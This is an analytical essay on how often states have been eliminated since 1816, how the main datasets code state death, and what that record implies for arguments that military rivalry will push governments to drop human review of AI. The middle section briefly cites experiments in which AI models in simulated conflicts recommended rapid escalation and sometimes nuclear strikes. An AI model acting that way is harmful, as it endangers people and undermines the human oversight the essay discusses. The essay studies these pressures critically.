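# How often states have been eliminated since 1816, why conquest declined after 1945, and what this implies for pressure to delegate to AI

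## What is state death, and why does its frequency bear on AI?

State death is the political scientists' term for the disappearance of a state as an independent actor in world politics. The land and most of the people remain, but no government deals with other countries in the old state's name. Poland disappeared in this way in 1795, when Austria, Prussia and Russia divided the last of its territory among themselves. Tanisha Fazal, in *State Death* (2007), the first book to study such cases systematically, started from a contrast. Nearly half of the states on a map of the world in 1816 no longer exist, yet since 1945 the disappearance of a state has been rare. (The usual lists of states begin in 1816, just after the Congress of Vienna had redrawn Europe at the end of the Napoleonic Wars.)

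The contrast matters to an old theory in international relations that competition between states is harsh enough to push them all towards the same methods. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have recently made a similar claim, that military rivalry will lead states to hand decisions to AI systems because those that refuse will lose out to those that do not. How convincing this claim is depends partly on what happens to states that lose.

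### The terms

By most definitions, a state is a government that controls a population and a territory. Punjab in the 1830s met this definition and also had a formidable army. Sovereignty is a government's claim to the final say within its borders and to independence in foreign affairs. A state can keep this claim even when a stronger neighbour violates it, as the Soviet Union did when it invaded Hungary in 1956 to keep the country in its alliance.

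Recognition means that other states accept that claim, usually through treaties and embassies, and it comes in degrees. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal, 2022) recounts that Britain signed treaties with Punjab and other Indian states, and that many Indian leaders saw these treaties as recognition of their statehood. But Britain never set up diplomatic missions there, and it annexed Punjab in 1849.

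Conquest, annexation and occupation are easily confused. Conquest means taking another state's territory by force, either all of it, as Iraq tried to do in Kuwait in 1990, or part of it. Annexation is a state's formal claim that territory it has taken now belongs to it, such as Russia's claim to Crimea in 2014. Occupation is military control of foreign territory without a transfer of sovereignty, as when the United States ran Iraq after the 2003 invasion.

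Fazal defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Others, including Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012) in *When States Die*, define it in nearly the same way. Under this definition, state death does not depend on whether borders change. Ukraine lost Crimea in 2014 but did not die, because the government in Kyiv kept making its own treaties. Iraq kept its borders in 2003, but Fazal counts the American occupation as a violent state death, meaning one brought about by force. East Germany died without violence in 1990, when it joined West Germany by agreement.

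Somalia is harder to classify. Its government collapsed in 1991, but no other state took over its foreign policy, so on Fazal's definition Somalia did not die. The international lawyer Pablo Moscoso de la Cuba treats such cases as state failure. He sees a legal puzzle in them, because the law requires a state to have an effective government, and it is unclear whether a country that has lost one is still a state. Douglas Lemke, in *How States Die*, does call Somalia's collapse a death. For Lemke, a state exists wherever state-like bodies control a populated territory, with or without diplomatic recognition. Somaliland, which broke away from Somalia and which hardly any government recognises, would then count as a state. Fazal has some sympathy with this view, and remarked in E-International Relations' interview *Tanisha Fazal* (2014) that secessionist regions like this sometimes control their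 territory better than the governments they want to leave. Because the number of state deaths depends on the definition, "state death" here has Fazal's meaning unless otherwise stated.

### Waltz's selection argument

Kenneth Waltz gave the theory its best-known form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to look after itself, and some do this better than others. John Mearsheimer, another theorist of great-power rivalry, summarises the next step in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009): states that conform to successful practices tend to rise to the top, and the others "fall by the wayside". Waltz borrowed the idea from economics. A firm that stumbles on a cheaper way of making shoes will prosper even if its owner doesn't know why, and its competitors must copy the method or risk bankruptcy.

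One attraction of the argument is that it assumes little about leaders. Waltz disliked the word "rationality" and did not assume that governments calculate well. On Mearsheimer's reading, Waltz expected states to ignore strategic logic fairly often, and to suffer when they did. The theory therefore depends mainly on that suffering, because without it nothing would push other states towards prudence.

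The harm could have its effect in two different ways, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

One is elimination: states with bad practices disappear, so the average state improves even though no government has changed its mind. This is fairly literally natural selection. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, lists the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for it: the members of a population vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and different variants spread at different rates. Hendrycks applies these conditions to AI systems, but they can also be tried on states. States clearly vary in how they organise their armies, and they tend to keep their habits from one year to the next. It is much less obvious that they die or grow at different rates *because* of those habits.

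Elimination is also slow unless states die often. Suppose that each state with some harmful practice has a 1 per cent chance of dying in any year (an invented figure) and never reforms. The share still alive after *t* years is 0.99 to the power *t*, which takes about 69 years to fall to one half. A process this slow does not explain why a government buys a particular weapons system this year.

The other way is imitation out of fear, when governments see what happened to another state and copy the winner before it happens to them. Waltz's example was the Prussian general staff, the permanent body of officers who planned Prussia's campaigns. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, the major continental powers and Japan soon imitated its staff system. Prussia also annexed Hanover and a few smaller German states, but Austria and France, the two great powers whose defeats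 impressed other governments, both survived. Waltz himself thought that states rarely die, whereas many firms do.

Fear can put pressure on states after far fewer state deaths than elimination requires. A single spectacular defeat may be enough, and so may a mistaken belief about why the loser lost. This makes the theory harder to test by counting deaths, because if threatened states copy their rivals in time and survive, strong pressure will coincide with a low death rate. A low count is therefore fairly direct evidence against elimination but weaker evidence against fear. To assess fear, one would also want to know what governments believed and what they copied.

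Twenty-five years after Waltz's book, Fazal (2004) observed in *State Death in the International System* that scholars commonly took survival to be the primary goal of states, but that nobody had systematically examined how often states died or why.

### The same argument about AI

Delegation to AI means letting AI systems make military or state decisions that people used to make, with less human review. Review here means any arrangement in which a person checks what the system proposes and can stop it. The argument that rivalry will force delegation has the following premises.

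1. AI gives a military advantage to the states that use it.
2. Human review slows AI systems down or otherwise weakens the advantage.
3. States that keep the review therefore fall behind states that drop it.
4. States that fall behind suffer severe punishment.
5. So states will drop the review.

Few authors state the argument this plainly, and most concentrate on the first three steps. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes AI systems that sift battlefield data faster than human officers can, which tempts commanders to rely on automated judgements. A human "in the loop" may then just click "accept, accept, accept". This comes close to the first two premises, but the paper does not draw the conclusion. It supports building AI into command and control, but still calls human oversight of key military decisions crucial.

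The second premise is open to doubt on military grounds alone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) grants that delegation could make decisions more rational, but lists reasons it might not. AI short of superintelligence may miss things that people grasp intuitively, it can inherit the biases of the states and designers that produce it, and an adversary may be able to manipulate it. A competent human check would give an army some protection against all of these problems. Whether the delay would do more harm than the blunders it prevents presumably depends on the task. Commanders may have only seconds to decide whether to shoot down an incoming missile, but can spend months planning an offensive.

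On the third premise, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) write in *Gradual Disempowerment* that countries relying on humans for defence, economic development or regulation might find themselves at a significant disadvantage against states willing to give AI more power. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the stronger claim that military leaders will "inevitably conclude" that AI systems should replace human operators. But it also suggests that each nation insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their forces. If rivals could agree on that and verify it, keeping the review would no longer put any of them at a disadvantage.

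The fourth premise gets much less attention. Hendrycks writes that companies and countries that resist the trend "will simply be outcompeted", while those that go along with it expand their influence. An outcompeted company loses its customers and closes, but an outcompeted country might cease to exist, lose a province, or merely have less influence at summits. Kulveit and colleagues say in their summary that decision-makers at all levels of society who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually be displaced by those who do not. They are milder about rivalry between states, where they mention only disadvantage and do not say what happens to a disadvantaged state.

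Other writers argue that fear pushes governments to delegate to AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that when one country develops new military AI, others feel they must match it quickly, and the haste encourages them to cut corners on testing and oversight. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) similarly argues that war and the threat of it can raise the perceived value of speed, scale and autonomy in weapons. This argument doesn't require states to die often, but it does require governments to believe that falling behind would be ruinous. Otherwise they would have little reason to risk delegating.

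And there is a risk to take. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites experiments in which AI models, placed in simulated conflicts, recommended rapid escalation and sometimes nuclear strikes, often without a clear strategic reason. A government that weighed the matter coolly would drop human review only if

*added chance of defeat × cost of defeat > expected cost of the AI's own errors*,

where the added chance of defeat is the part that comes from keeping the review. The fourth premise concerns the cost of defeat. If losing a war usually meant the end of the state, a small military disadvantage could justify a great deal of recklessness. With a lower cost of defeat, the disadvantage would have to be larger, or the AI more reliable, before delegation made sense.

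The record of state death bears on this fourth premise. The history of Poland or Korea may contain a good deal of information about what happens to states that lose, but it contains none about how fast an AI system can choose a target or whether a tired officer improves on its choice.

### What the record could measure

The rate of state death limits how much elimination can shape the practices of surviving states. When hardly any states die, this influence must be small, whatever caused the few deaths. A high rate would not by itself show that the influence was large, because states can die for reasons unrelated to their armies' methods.

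The selection argument also requires that states die because of military lag, that is, because they are behind rivals in weapons, organisation or military technology. If states died mainly because of their location, deaths could be frequent without favouring the states with the most modern forces. We therefore need to ask whether weak states die more often than strong ones, as well as how often states die. Even a firm link between weakness and death would not quite show that lag leads to death, because the usual measures of national power count things like soldiers, steel production and population. A state with an up-to-date army can score low on them because it is small, and delegating decisions to AI would not change its size, though it might help a state that lags.

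*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that automated nuclear decision-making might appeal particularly to weaker states that are losing ground, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions. If weak states do face a much higher risk of death, they would also face the most pressure to delegate to AI, and a single death rate for all states would hide this difference.

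A defeated state can survive and still suffer serious losses. It may give up territory, as France gave up Alsace and part of Lorraine in 1871. A foreign power may replace its government without taking land, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956. Or it may become a client, dependent on a stronger state for its security and less free to set its own policies. These outcomes need not appear in a count of state deaths, but some of them are frightening enough to change what governments do. Individual politicians and generals decide whether to keep human review, and they have their own positions to lose. A president driven from office by an invading army has lost nearly everything he personally had to lose, even if his country survives.

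## How do researchers decide which states exist and which have died?

To calculate how often states die, researchers need a list of the states that existed in each year. There are several of these state lists, each compiled using stated criteria. They broadly agree about the present but disagree widely about the nineteenth century. If a list omits a kingdom, statistics based on that list will not count its death, even if an army conquered it.

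### The Correlates of War list

Much of the statistical research on war uses the list of states kept by the Correlates of War Project, which the political scientist J. David Singer founded at the University of Michigan in 1963. Under the project's *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024), a state before 1920 needed more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions from both Britain and France, each headed by at least a chargé d'affaires (one rank below a full envoy). After 1920, a country qualifies if it is a member of the League of Nations or the United Nations, or if it has more than 500,000 people and missions from any two major powers.

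Singer and Melvin Small explained in 1982 that they wanted states large enough to be "a player more than a pawn" in world politics. They had planned to ask whether most governments recognised a country, but found that before the First World War the majority followed Britain and France, so missions from those two countries could substitute for a survey of all governments. They counted missions rather than recognition because a government might recognise a new country but send no diplomats for decades, as happened in much of Latin America after the 1820s. Teorell (2022) notes in *The Diplomatic Representation (DipRep) Codebook* that Argentina declared independence in 1816 but does not enter the list until 1841.

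This delay is a particular problem for studying state death, because a state enters the list only if it survives until the diplomats arrive. If a neighbour had conquered Argentina in 1830, the list would show no death. States that died young are therefore likely to be missing, which makes the early nineteenth century look safer than it was.

The population threshold also removes some state deaths from the count. Small and Singer found that raising it to one million would exclude Modena, Parma and Electoral Hesse, among others, for the whole period from 1816 to 1919. All three disappeared during the unification of Italy and Germany, so the higher threshold would have left out three deaths.

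In several cases the compilers overrode their own criteria. India belonged to the League of Nations, but they left it out for the 1920s and 1930s because Britain ran its foreign policy. They left out Manchukuo, Japan's puppet state in north-east China, and wartime Slovakia on similar grounds, although more than 25 states had recognised Slovakia. They included Nepal, which no major power had recognised, because almost all observers considered it independent. Control over foreign policy, Fazal's test of whether a state is alive, also decided some of these hard cases.

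A further rule covers military occupation. A government forced by war into exile or a corner of its own country stays on the list as long as it keeps an independent force of at least 100,000 in active combat. Belgium and Serbia met this condition in the First World War, when the Central Powers overran almost all of their territory. In the Second World War the Dutch and Polish forces fell short of 100,000, and the Free French reached that number only around the liberation of Paris in 1944.

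WeSIS's *Country codes*, a table from a social-policy database that mostly follows the Correlates of War coding, shows occupations as gaps in a country's independence. The Netherlands has a gap from 1940 to 1945 and France from 1942 to 1944. Haiti has one from 1915 to 1934 and the Dominican Republic from 1916 to 1924, both for American occupations. Counting each gap as a state death would produce many deaths around 1940, most of them reversed within five years.

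WeSIS treats later occupations less consistently. It records an American occupation of the Dominican Republic in 1965–66, a Soviet one of Czechoslovakia in 1968–69 and an American one of Grenada in 1983–85, but only the Dominican occupation interrupts the country's independence in the table. There are so few candidates for violent state death after 1945 that two or three decisions like these can noticeably change the total.

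### Gleditsch and Ward

Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and Michael Ward published a revised list of states in 1999, after examining problems in the Correlates of War classification. According to Our World in Data's *Sovereign state*, their criteria require that a territory's administration be relatively autonomous and that both local actors and other states consider the country independent. They don't require an embassy from any particular country. The main list includes only countries with at least 250,000 people, and smaller countries go on a separate list of microstates.

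The two lists also differ in how they treat mergers. *G&W and COW country code differences* (Beger 2023) shows that Gleditsch and Ward treat united Germany as a continuation of West Germany and united Yemen as a continuation of North Yemen. The Correlates of War list ends both Germanies on 2 October 1990 and both Yemens on 21 May 1990, and gives the united countries different codes. A researcher who counted every end date as a death would therefore find four deaths in these mergers on the Correlates of War list and two on Gleditsch and Ward's. None of these deaths was violent, so the disagreement affects the total number of deaths but not the record of conquest.

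The guide to peacesciencer, a software package for conflict researchers, argues that people often overstate the differences between these two lists. It offers a guess that combining them causes no trouble in more than 90 per cent of applications. That may well be right for a study of trade or alliances, where a few odd dates make little difference among thousands of observations. But researchers studying state death are trying to explain the dates on which states leave the list, and there are few of those.

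### Fazal's treaties

Fazal's *State Membership in the International System* keeps the Correlates of War population threshold but broadens the test of recognition to include states that had concluded a treaty of alliance, commerce or navigation with Britain or France. Fazal searched both countries' archives for such treaties, and as a result added a number of states to the list and gave many others an earlier starting date. This partly corrects the omission of states that died before diplomats arrived.

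The change matters a great deal in India, where Britain had treaties but no diplomatic missions, so Fazal's rule can include Indian states that the original rule leaves out. A treaty is arguably better evidence than an embassy, since a government that negotiates an alliance with a ruler presumably thinks the ruler can uphold it. But the treaties still had to be with Britain or France, so a Balinese kingdom that dealt only with its neighbours and the Dutch would not be counted, whatever its size.

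### The International System(s) Dataset

Ryan Griffiths and Charles Butcher went further and dropped the special role of Britain and France. In *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816--2011* (2013), they object that the older requirement excludes entire systems of states that dealt mainly with one another, and that the Correlates of War list is inconsistent about size. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, enters the list in 2000 because it joined the United Nations. The free city of Frankfurt, with about 90,000, never appears, although Prussia annexed it in 1866.

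The first version of the International System(s) Dataset (ISD) required a state to have a population of at least 100,000 and found 363 states between 1816 and 2011, of which 100 were completely new. Butcher and Griffiths (2020), in *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2*, lowered the threshold to 10,000. A state must also have autonomy over a specific population, and its sovereignty must be either uncontested or acknowledged by "the relevant international actors". Our World in Data says more concretely that the state controls much of its territory, its peers recognise it, and it conducts its own foreign relations.

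Version 2 contains 482 states up to 2016. The compilers kept 286 states from version 1 unchanged, altered the dates of 76 and added 120. They removed one, Swat, in what is now Pakistan, because they no longer thought it met the criteria. The lower threshold accounts for much of the increase, and more thorough research for the rest. Fourteen researchers, including the two authors, worked on the data for three years.

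Many of the additions are African states that the older lists had missed, such as the Benin Empire, which ended in 1897, and Bunyoro in what is now Uganda. Others are sultanates and kingdoms in present-day Indonesia, small states in India, and Māori polities in New Zealand. The additions also include European states, mostly tiny German principalities like Reuss-Greiz and Schaumburg-Lippe. In their article on the new version, *States and their International Relations Since 1816* (2020), Butcher and Griffiths attribute the earlier omissions to a Eurocentric bias in quantitative research on international relations.

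It is hard to say when many of these states ended, or even how many times. Gianyar, a kingdom on Bali, appears three times, with end dates in 1842, 1883 and 1900. Jaisalmer, in Rajasthan, is listed as ending in 1818, when its ruler accepted British protection, but his descendants kept the throne until after India became independent in 1947. The early date fits Fazal's definition because Jaisalmer could no longer conduct its own foreign policy. A historian interested in who governed the population would choose the later date. Version 2 moves the end date of Fouta Djallon, a state in West Africa, from 1896 to 1887.

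Butcher and Griffiths also coded variables on recognition, borders and conflict, but only for 1816 to 1920 and mainly for states missing from the Correlates of War list. The dataset is therefore much better for describing the deaths of those states than for comparing violent state deaths before and after 1945, which requires classifying the later cases from other evidence.

### States that nobody recognises

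Even this broad list includes a state only if somebody acknowledges it, or at least nobody contests it. Lemke's 2025 redefinition drops this requirement and so adds what he calls territorial contenders, which control people and land without diplomatic recognition. The Islamic State was one after it captured parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014. Contenders usually have armed forces and raise revenue, and *Territorial Contenders in World Politics* (Lemke and Crabtree 2020) also describes them as actors that compete for survival with no authority above them. On that description, they belong in any test of Waltz's theory, perhaps more than countries with a seat at the United Nations do.

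An earlier version of the data, which Lemke and Crabtree (2019) describe in *Territorial Contenders*, contains 187 contenders inside 62 sovereign states. The average contender had about 1.5 million residents and about 9,000 troops, and roughly 80 per cent of contenders experienced conflict. By Lemke and Crabtree's figures, a sovereign state had an average of 0.44 contenders on its territory in a given year. They also write that contenders outnumber sovereign states by three to one, but this seems to compare all 187 contenders with only the 62 states that contained them. The data contain 1,942 yearly observations, or about ten per contender, so contenders are mostly short-lived, and many end when the recognised government defeats them militarily. Including them multiplies the number of state deaths available for study.

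Lemke also wants to include every form of death, arguing that many theories can't be tested fairly on a few kinds of event among a few kinds of actor. Gleditsch, who helped to compile the 1999 list, praises the new data but notes that Lemke counts it as a state death when a territorial contender replaces a government. Gleditsch asks why a change of regime by a group that holds no territory shouldn't then count too. On Lemke's approach, the Taliban's capture of Kabul in 2021 would presumably be a death, because the Taliban already governed parts of Afghanistan. A coup by officers in the capital would not be, though the two events might differ little for ordinary Afghans.

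The older lists miss unrecognised states such as Nagorno-Karabakh, a mountainous region of Azerbaijan. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Armenians there ran their own republic, with a government in Stepanakert. It covered about 4,400 square kilometres and had fewer than 150,000 people, according to New Books Network's *Ashes of Our Fathers*. No member of the United Nations recognised it, not even Armenia. Azerbaijan attacked in September 2023, and the fighting ended within two days. The ceasefire terms required the republic to dissolve by 1 January 2024, as Meduza's *A clash of nostalgias* (2023) reports, and almost the entire Armenian population fled.

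Judged by control over people and land, this was a violent and unusually complete state death. The Correlates of War list does not record it, since Azerbaijan appears there as a single state before and after. The International System(s) Dataset would also exclude it because, although the republic was large enough, Azerbaijan contested its sovereignty throughout. Leaving it out is defensible. Other governments regarded the territory as Azerbaijan's, so its recapture counts as a conquest only if the republic was a state.

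Olesya Vartanyan writes in the De facto states research unit's *How Statelets Die* that Armenia lost most of its army in the 2020 war and could no longer defend Nagorno-Karabakh. Russian peacekeepers took over its protection, but Moscow cared more about its relations with Azerbaijan. Vartanyan thinks the quality of the republic's own government made very little difference to its survival. Military weakness does seem to have ended the republic, but much of that weakness was Armenia's.

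### Four disputed cases

The table applies the definitions to four cases from different periods. Fazal counts Iraq as a violent death, and Lemke counts both Iraq and Somalia. Most of the other entries follow from the published criteria, though compilers sometimes override these, as they did for Nepal. The table omits Gleditsch and Ward's list because applying a phrase like "relatively autonomous" to any of the four cases requires further judgement.

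| Case | Correlates of War | Fazal | International System(s) Dataset | Lemke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punjab, 1849 | No death: never qualified as a state | Violent death | Death | Death |
| Kuwait, 1990 | No death: remained a UN member | Violent death, reversed in 1991 | Fails the criteria until 1991 | Death |
| Somalia, 1991 | No death: independent without a break since 1960 | No death: no other state took over | Doubtful: no government controlled much of the territory | Death |
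| Iraq, 2003 | No death: remained a UN member | Violent death | Fails the criteria during the occupation | Death |

Punjab had millions of people, but it was never a state under the original Correlates of War rule because it had no British diplomatic mission. The Correlates of War Project classifies a listed state's war against an independent entity that does not qualify for the list as an "imperial war", and Britain's wars against Punjab fit that description. Sindh, which Britain annexed in 1843, does not qualify for the list either. Researchers who do count Punjab as a state could still disagree about when it died, because a treaty of December 1846 gave a British official in Lahore authority over every department of its government, more than two years before the formal annexation.

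Kuwait is hard to classify under the Correlates of War rules. Iraq declared it a province in August 1990, and the Kuwaiti government fled to Saudi Arabia with far fewer than 100,000 soldiers. When Germany invaded the Netherlands, the country came off the list because its forces were too small, even though it had been a member of the League of Nations. By the same reasoning, Kuwait should come off for seven months, although the rule about UN membership suggests it should stay on. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) describes the episode as an attempted annexation, which a US-led coalition defeated in early 1991. Whether it counts as a state death depends on how long one thinks a state must be gone to be considered dead.

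The United States and its allies governed Iraq through an occupation authority until June 2004. Iraq kept its UN membership, but Fazal counts this as a state death because the authority took over the country's foreign policy. The Correlates of War compilers excluded India between the wars on similar grounds. If they applied the same reasoning to Iraq, they would remove it from their list of states for about a year.

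Somalia is the only one of the four cases that Lemke counts as a death and Fazal does not, although it went without a functioning central government for much longer than either occupation lasted.

### How the choices change the measured decline

Lowering the population threshold makes the decline in the number of deaths steeper. All the new states that Butcher and Griffiths list had died by the end of 1944, most of them long before, so including them adds over a hundred deaths before 1945 and none after. The effect on the annual death *rate* is smaller, because each of these states also adds years in which it survived. Klungkung, another Balinese kingdom, adds one death in 1911 but also 96 years of existence.

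A low population threshold lowers the death rate after 1945 because it adds very small countries that nobody has tried to conquer. The Correlates of War list also includes these countries, since UN membership overrides its population rule, but it leaves out the small states of the nineteenth century. Its recent death rate is therefore lower than it would be if the list required 500,000 people throughout, and it omits many earlier deaths that a threshold of 10,000 throughout would include.

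How much of the decline in state death is a decline in *violent* death depends on how researchers classify the endings. Version 2 gives nine of the small German states the same end date, 18 August 1866, when eight of them signed a treaty of alliance with Prussia that led to the North German Confederation. The ninth, Reuss-Greiz, had sided with Austria and joined only in September, under a peace treaty. Prussia had just defeated Austria and was about to annex Hanover. A coder could reasonably call the eight endings voluntary unification, though the governments that signed can't have felt very free to refuse.

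Counting colonial conquests changes the results even more. Butcher and Griffiths code the takeover of a distant territory as "colonization" and other foreign takeovers as "conquest / annexation". Britain's seizure of Benin and Prussia's of Frankfurt therefore fall into different categories, and a researcher who counted only "conquest / annexation" would miss much of what European armies did in Africa. Including colonial conquests makes the decline after 1945 look much steeper but also harder to interpret. By 1914 the empires had already absorbed most of the states they could easily defeat, so conquest may have declined partly because the most vulnerable states were gone.

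Counting occupations without annexation usually has the opposite effect and makes the decline after 1945 look smaller. Suppose a strict definition yields 40 violent deaths before 1945 and 2 after it (invented figures), a ratio of 20 to 1. If a looser definition adds five occupations to each period, the totals become 45 and 7, and the ratio drops to about 6 to 1. The added cases affect the later period far more because it had so few deaths to begin with. The real additions would not be equal, since the earlier period would gain the American occupations of Haiti and the Dominican Republic and the German occupations of the Second World War. Still, counting Iraq would change the postwar figure proportionally much more than counting Haiti would change the prewar one.

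Counting collapse without a conqueror as state death adds cases like Somalia to the years after 1945, which makes the overall decline in state death smaller. It has no bearing on whether states have stopped conquering one another. Such cases are ambiguous for Waltz's argument because a state that falls apart has failed to survive, but no better-armed rival eliminated it.

Including territorial contenders changes the postwar record most, because recognised governments have continued to destroy them by force since 1945. A researcher who leaves them out can show that the violent death of *recognised* states has become rare, but not that armies have stopped destroying governments and taking their land. Azerbaijan's 2023 attack on Nagorno-Karabakh would count as a violent death under Lemke's definition but not under any of the others.

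## How often have states died since 1816?

Fazal has published two sets of totals that are easy to confuse because both include the fraction one quarter. The 2004 article used the Correlates of War list. According to study notes on the article, Fazal counted 202 states, of which 50 (about a quarter) died between 1816 and 1992, 35 of them violently (about 17 per cent of all states). But in 2022 Fazal wrote that about a quarter of all states had died *violently* between 1816 and 1945 alone. On a list of around 200 states, that would be roughly 50 violent deaths, compared with 35 over the longer period in the 2004 count.

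The 2007 book's longer list of states probably explains most of the gap. Britain later annexed many of the states that Fazal added because of their treaties, including Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab. If the added states died violently more often than those already listed, they raised the share as well as the total.

Fazal also calculated that a state disappeared every three years, on average, from 1816 to 1945. That makes about 43 state deaths in 130 years, when there were roughly a third as many states as today.

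### Most deaths came in two bursts

The dates of state deaths cluster heavily. *states2016*, a copy of the Correlates of War list for the statistical software R, has 243 rows, one for each unbroken spell of membership. France has two because it dropped off the list during the German occupation. In 2016 there were 195 current members (the 193 members of the United Nations, plus Kosovo and Taiwan), so 48 spells had ended, 40 of them by 1945 and eight afterwards. Forty in 130 years is one every three and a quarter years, very close to Fazal's average of one every three years, although the two lists differ.

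Fourteen of the 40 state deaths fall between 1860 and 1871. Five Italian states became part of the new Kingdom of Italy: Tuscany, Modena, Parma, the Papal States and the Two Sicilies. In Germany, Prussia annexed Hanover and Electoral Hesse, and six other states, including Bavaria and Saxony, gave up their independence to Prussian-led federations. The only case outside Italy and Germany is Paraguay, which lost a ruinous war against its neighbours and whose first period of statehood in the data ends in 1870.

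Another 18 state deaths occurred between 1936 and 1945. The first were Italy's conquest of Ethiopia and Germany's annexation of Austria, and the last were the Allied occupations of Germany and Japan. Most of these countries were back on the list within a decade. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which the Soviet Union annexed in 1940, did not return until 1991.

That leaves only eight deaths on this list for the other 108 years before 1945, or less than one a decade. France took over Tunisia and Morocco, Britain occupied Egypt, and Japan took control of Korea. The United States occupied Cuba, Haiti and the Dominican Republic. Austria-Hungary broke up in 1918.

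### Many more states died in Asia and Africa

The International System(s) Dataset gives much higher totals. Of its 482 states, only about 195 still existed in 2016, so nearly 290 had ended, about six times as many as on the Correlates of War list. (A few, like Gianyar, count more than once.)

Griffiths (2025) writes in *Colonization* that the world had more states in 1825 than it has today, and that most of them fell to European colonial powers. The dataset allows a rough check of the comparison with today. Its first version had 134 states in 1816. Of the 120 states that Butcher and Griffiths added in the second version, 93 existed in that year, which brings the total to about 227. The number then fell to a low point shortly before the First World War and rose quickly only after 1945, when the colonial empires broke up.

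The end dates of the 120 additions show when the losses came:

| Years | Additions that ended | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 1816–1859 | 37 | British expansion in India, Dutch expansion in the East Indies, local wars in Africa and South-East Asia |
| 1860–1879 | 25 | German unification (12 states ended in 1866 alone) |
| 1880–1911 | 56 | The European partition of Africa, Dutch conquests in Bali and Sulawesi |
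| 1912–1944 | 2 | Jabal Shammar in Arabia (1921), Aussa in the Horn of Africa (1944) |

Nearly half of the added states ended between 1880 and 1911, and about two thirds of those were African. Non-European states also eliminated some of the added states. Siam destroyed Vientiane, in what is now Laos, in 1827, and Ethiopia absorbed the small kingdoms of Gera, Gomma and Gumma in the late nineteenth century.

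Some of the endings were not conquests. Four Māori polities in New Zealand end in the dataset on 28 October 1835, when a group of chiefs signed a declaration of independence. Butcher and Griffiths treat the declaration as the start of a single New Zealand state, which lasted until Britain took sovereignty in 1840. That makes five state deaths without a war. The dataset has a variable for violent endings, but it defines violence as the killing of civilians or combatants. Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938 met no armed resistance, so it might not count as violent, though few people would call it voluntary.

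The 120 additions existed for a combined total of about 5,900 years after 1816, so they died at a rate of about 2 per cent a year. This rate can't be applied to all states outside Europe, because the additions include only states that died, which inflates it. The additions do show that the Correlates of War list omits many state deaths.

### The deaths since 1945

The usual examples of state death since 1945 include some that the datasets do not count and leave out two that they do.

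| Kind | State | Year | Does the Correlates of War list end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | South Vietnam | 1975 | Yes |
| Conquest | Kuwait | 1990 (restored 1991) | No |
| Occupation | Afghanistan | 2001 | No |
| Occupation | Iraq | 2003 | No |
| Merger | Syria | 1958 (separate again 1961) | Yes |
| Merger | Zanzibar | 1964 | Yes |
| Merger | East and West Germany | 1990 | Yes, both |
| Merger | North and South Yemen | 1990 | Yes, both |
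| Dissolution | Soviet Union | 1991 | No: continues as Russia |
| Dissolution | Yugoslavia | 1991–92 | No: continues as Serbia |
| Dissolution | Czechoslovakia | 1992 | Yes |

South Vietnam is the only state on the Correlates of War list that another state has conquered and permanently absorbed since 1945. This case is debatable, since many people regard the Vietnam War as a civil war between two governments that both claimed the whole country. Iraq's occupation of Kuwait is a clearer case of one state conquering another, but it lasted only seven months.

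Fazal counts both Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, while noting that the United States did not seek either country's territory. Iraq fits the definition better because it had an occupation authority. Afghanistan instead had an Afghan interim government within weeks of the Taliban's fall, though that government depended heavily on foreign troops.

People tend to forget two mergers. Syria joined Egypt in the United Arab Republic for three and a half years, and Zanzibar had been independent for four months when it united with Tanganyika to form Tanzania.

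The Soviet Union, the largest country in the world when it broke up in 1991, is the most surprising absence. Butcher and Griffiths treat Belarus as having seceded from it, because the remaining state continued as Russia. They find it harder to argue that Austria-Hungary continued as Austria. The Correlates of War compilers also treat Russia as the same state as the Soviet Union, and Serbia as the same state as Yugoslavia. Czechoslovakia is therefore the only one of the three communist federations that broke up in the early 1990s whose end counts as a death on their list.

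Czechoslovakia's is the most recent state death in the Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership (v2024)* (2025), which runs to December 2024. The Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership Codebook V2024* lists Montenegro as a new member in 2006 and Kosovo in 2008, and South Sudan joined in 2011.

Eight states have died since 1945 on the narrowest count, one of them violently. Including Kuwait, Afghanistan and Iraq brings the total to eleven, of which four died violently. Adding the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia brings it to thirteen.

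A looser definition of violent death would add eight cases and bring the total to twelve, although it would also add many cases before 1945. The Soviet Union imposed governments by invasion in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, as Vietnam did in Cambodia in 1979. American troops occupied the Dominican Republic in 1965 and Grenada in 1983. India took Hyderabad in 1948, China took over Tibet in 1950–51, and Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975, nine days after the territory declared independence. None of these last three was on the Correlates of War list at the time.

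### The annual rate before and after 1945

Comparing the two periods fairly means allowing for the number of states, because a world with three times as many states should have three times as many deaths if each faces the same danger. The usual unit is the state-year, one state existing for one year. The hazard rate, the chance that a state alive at the start of a year dies during it, is then approximately

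*number of deaths ÷ number of state-years*.

Fazal's round figures give a first estimate. A third of today's 195 states is 65, and one death every three years among 65 states is 1 ÷ (3 × 65), or about 0.5 per cent per state per year. At the old rate, the about 12,000 state-years since 1945 would have produced about 60 deaths.

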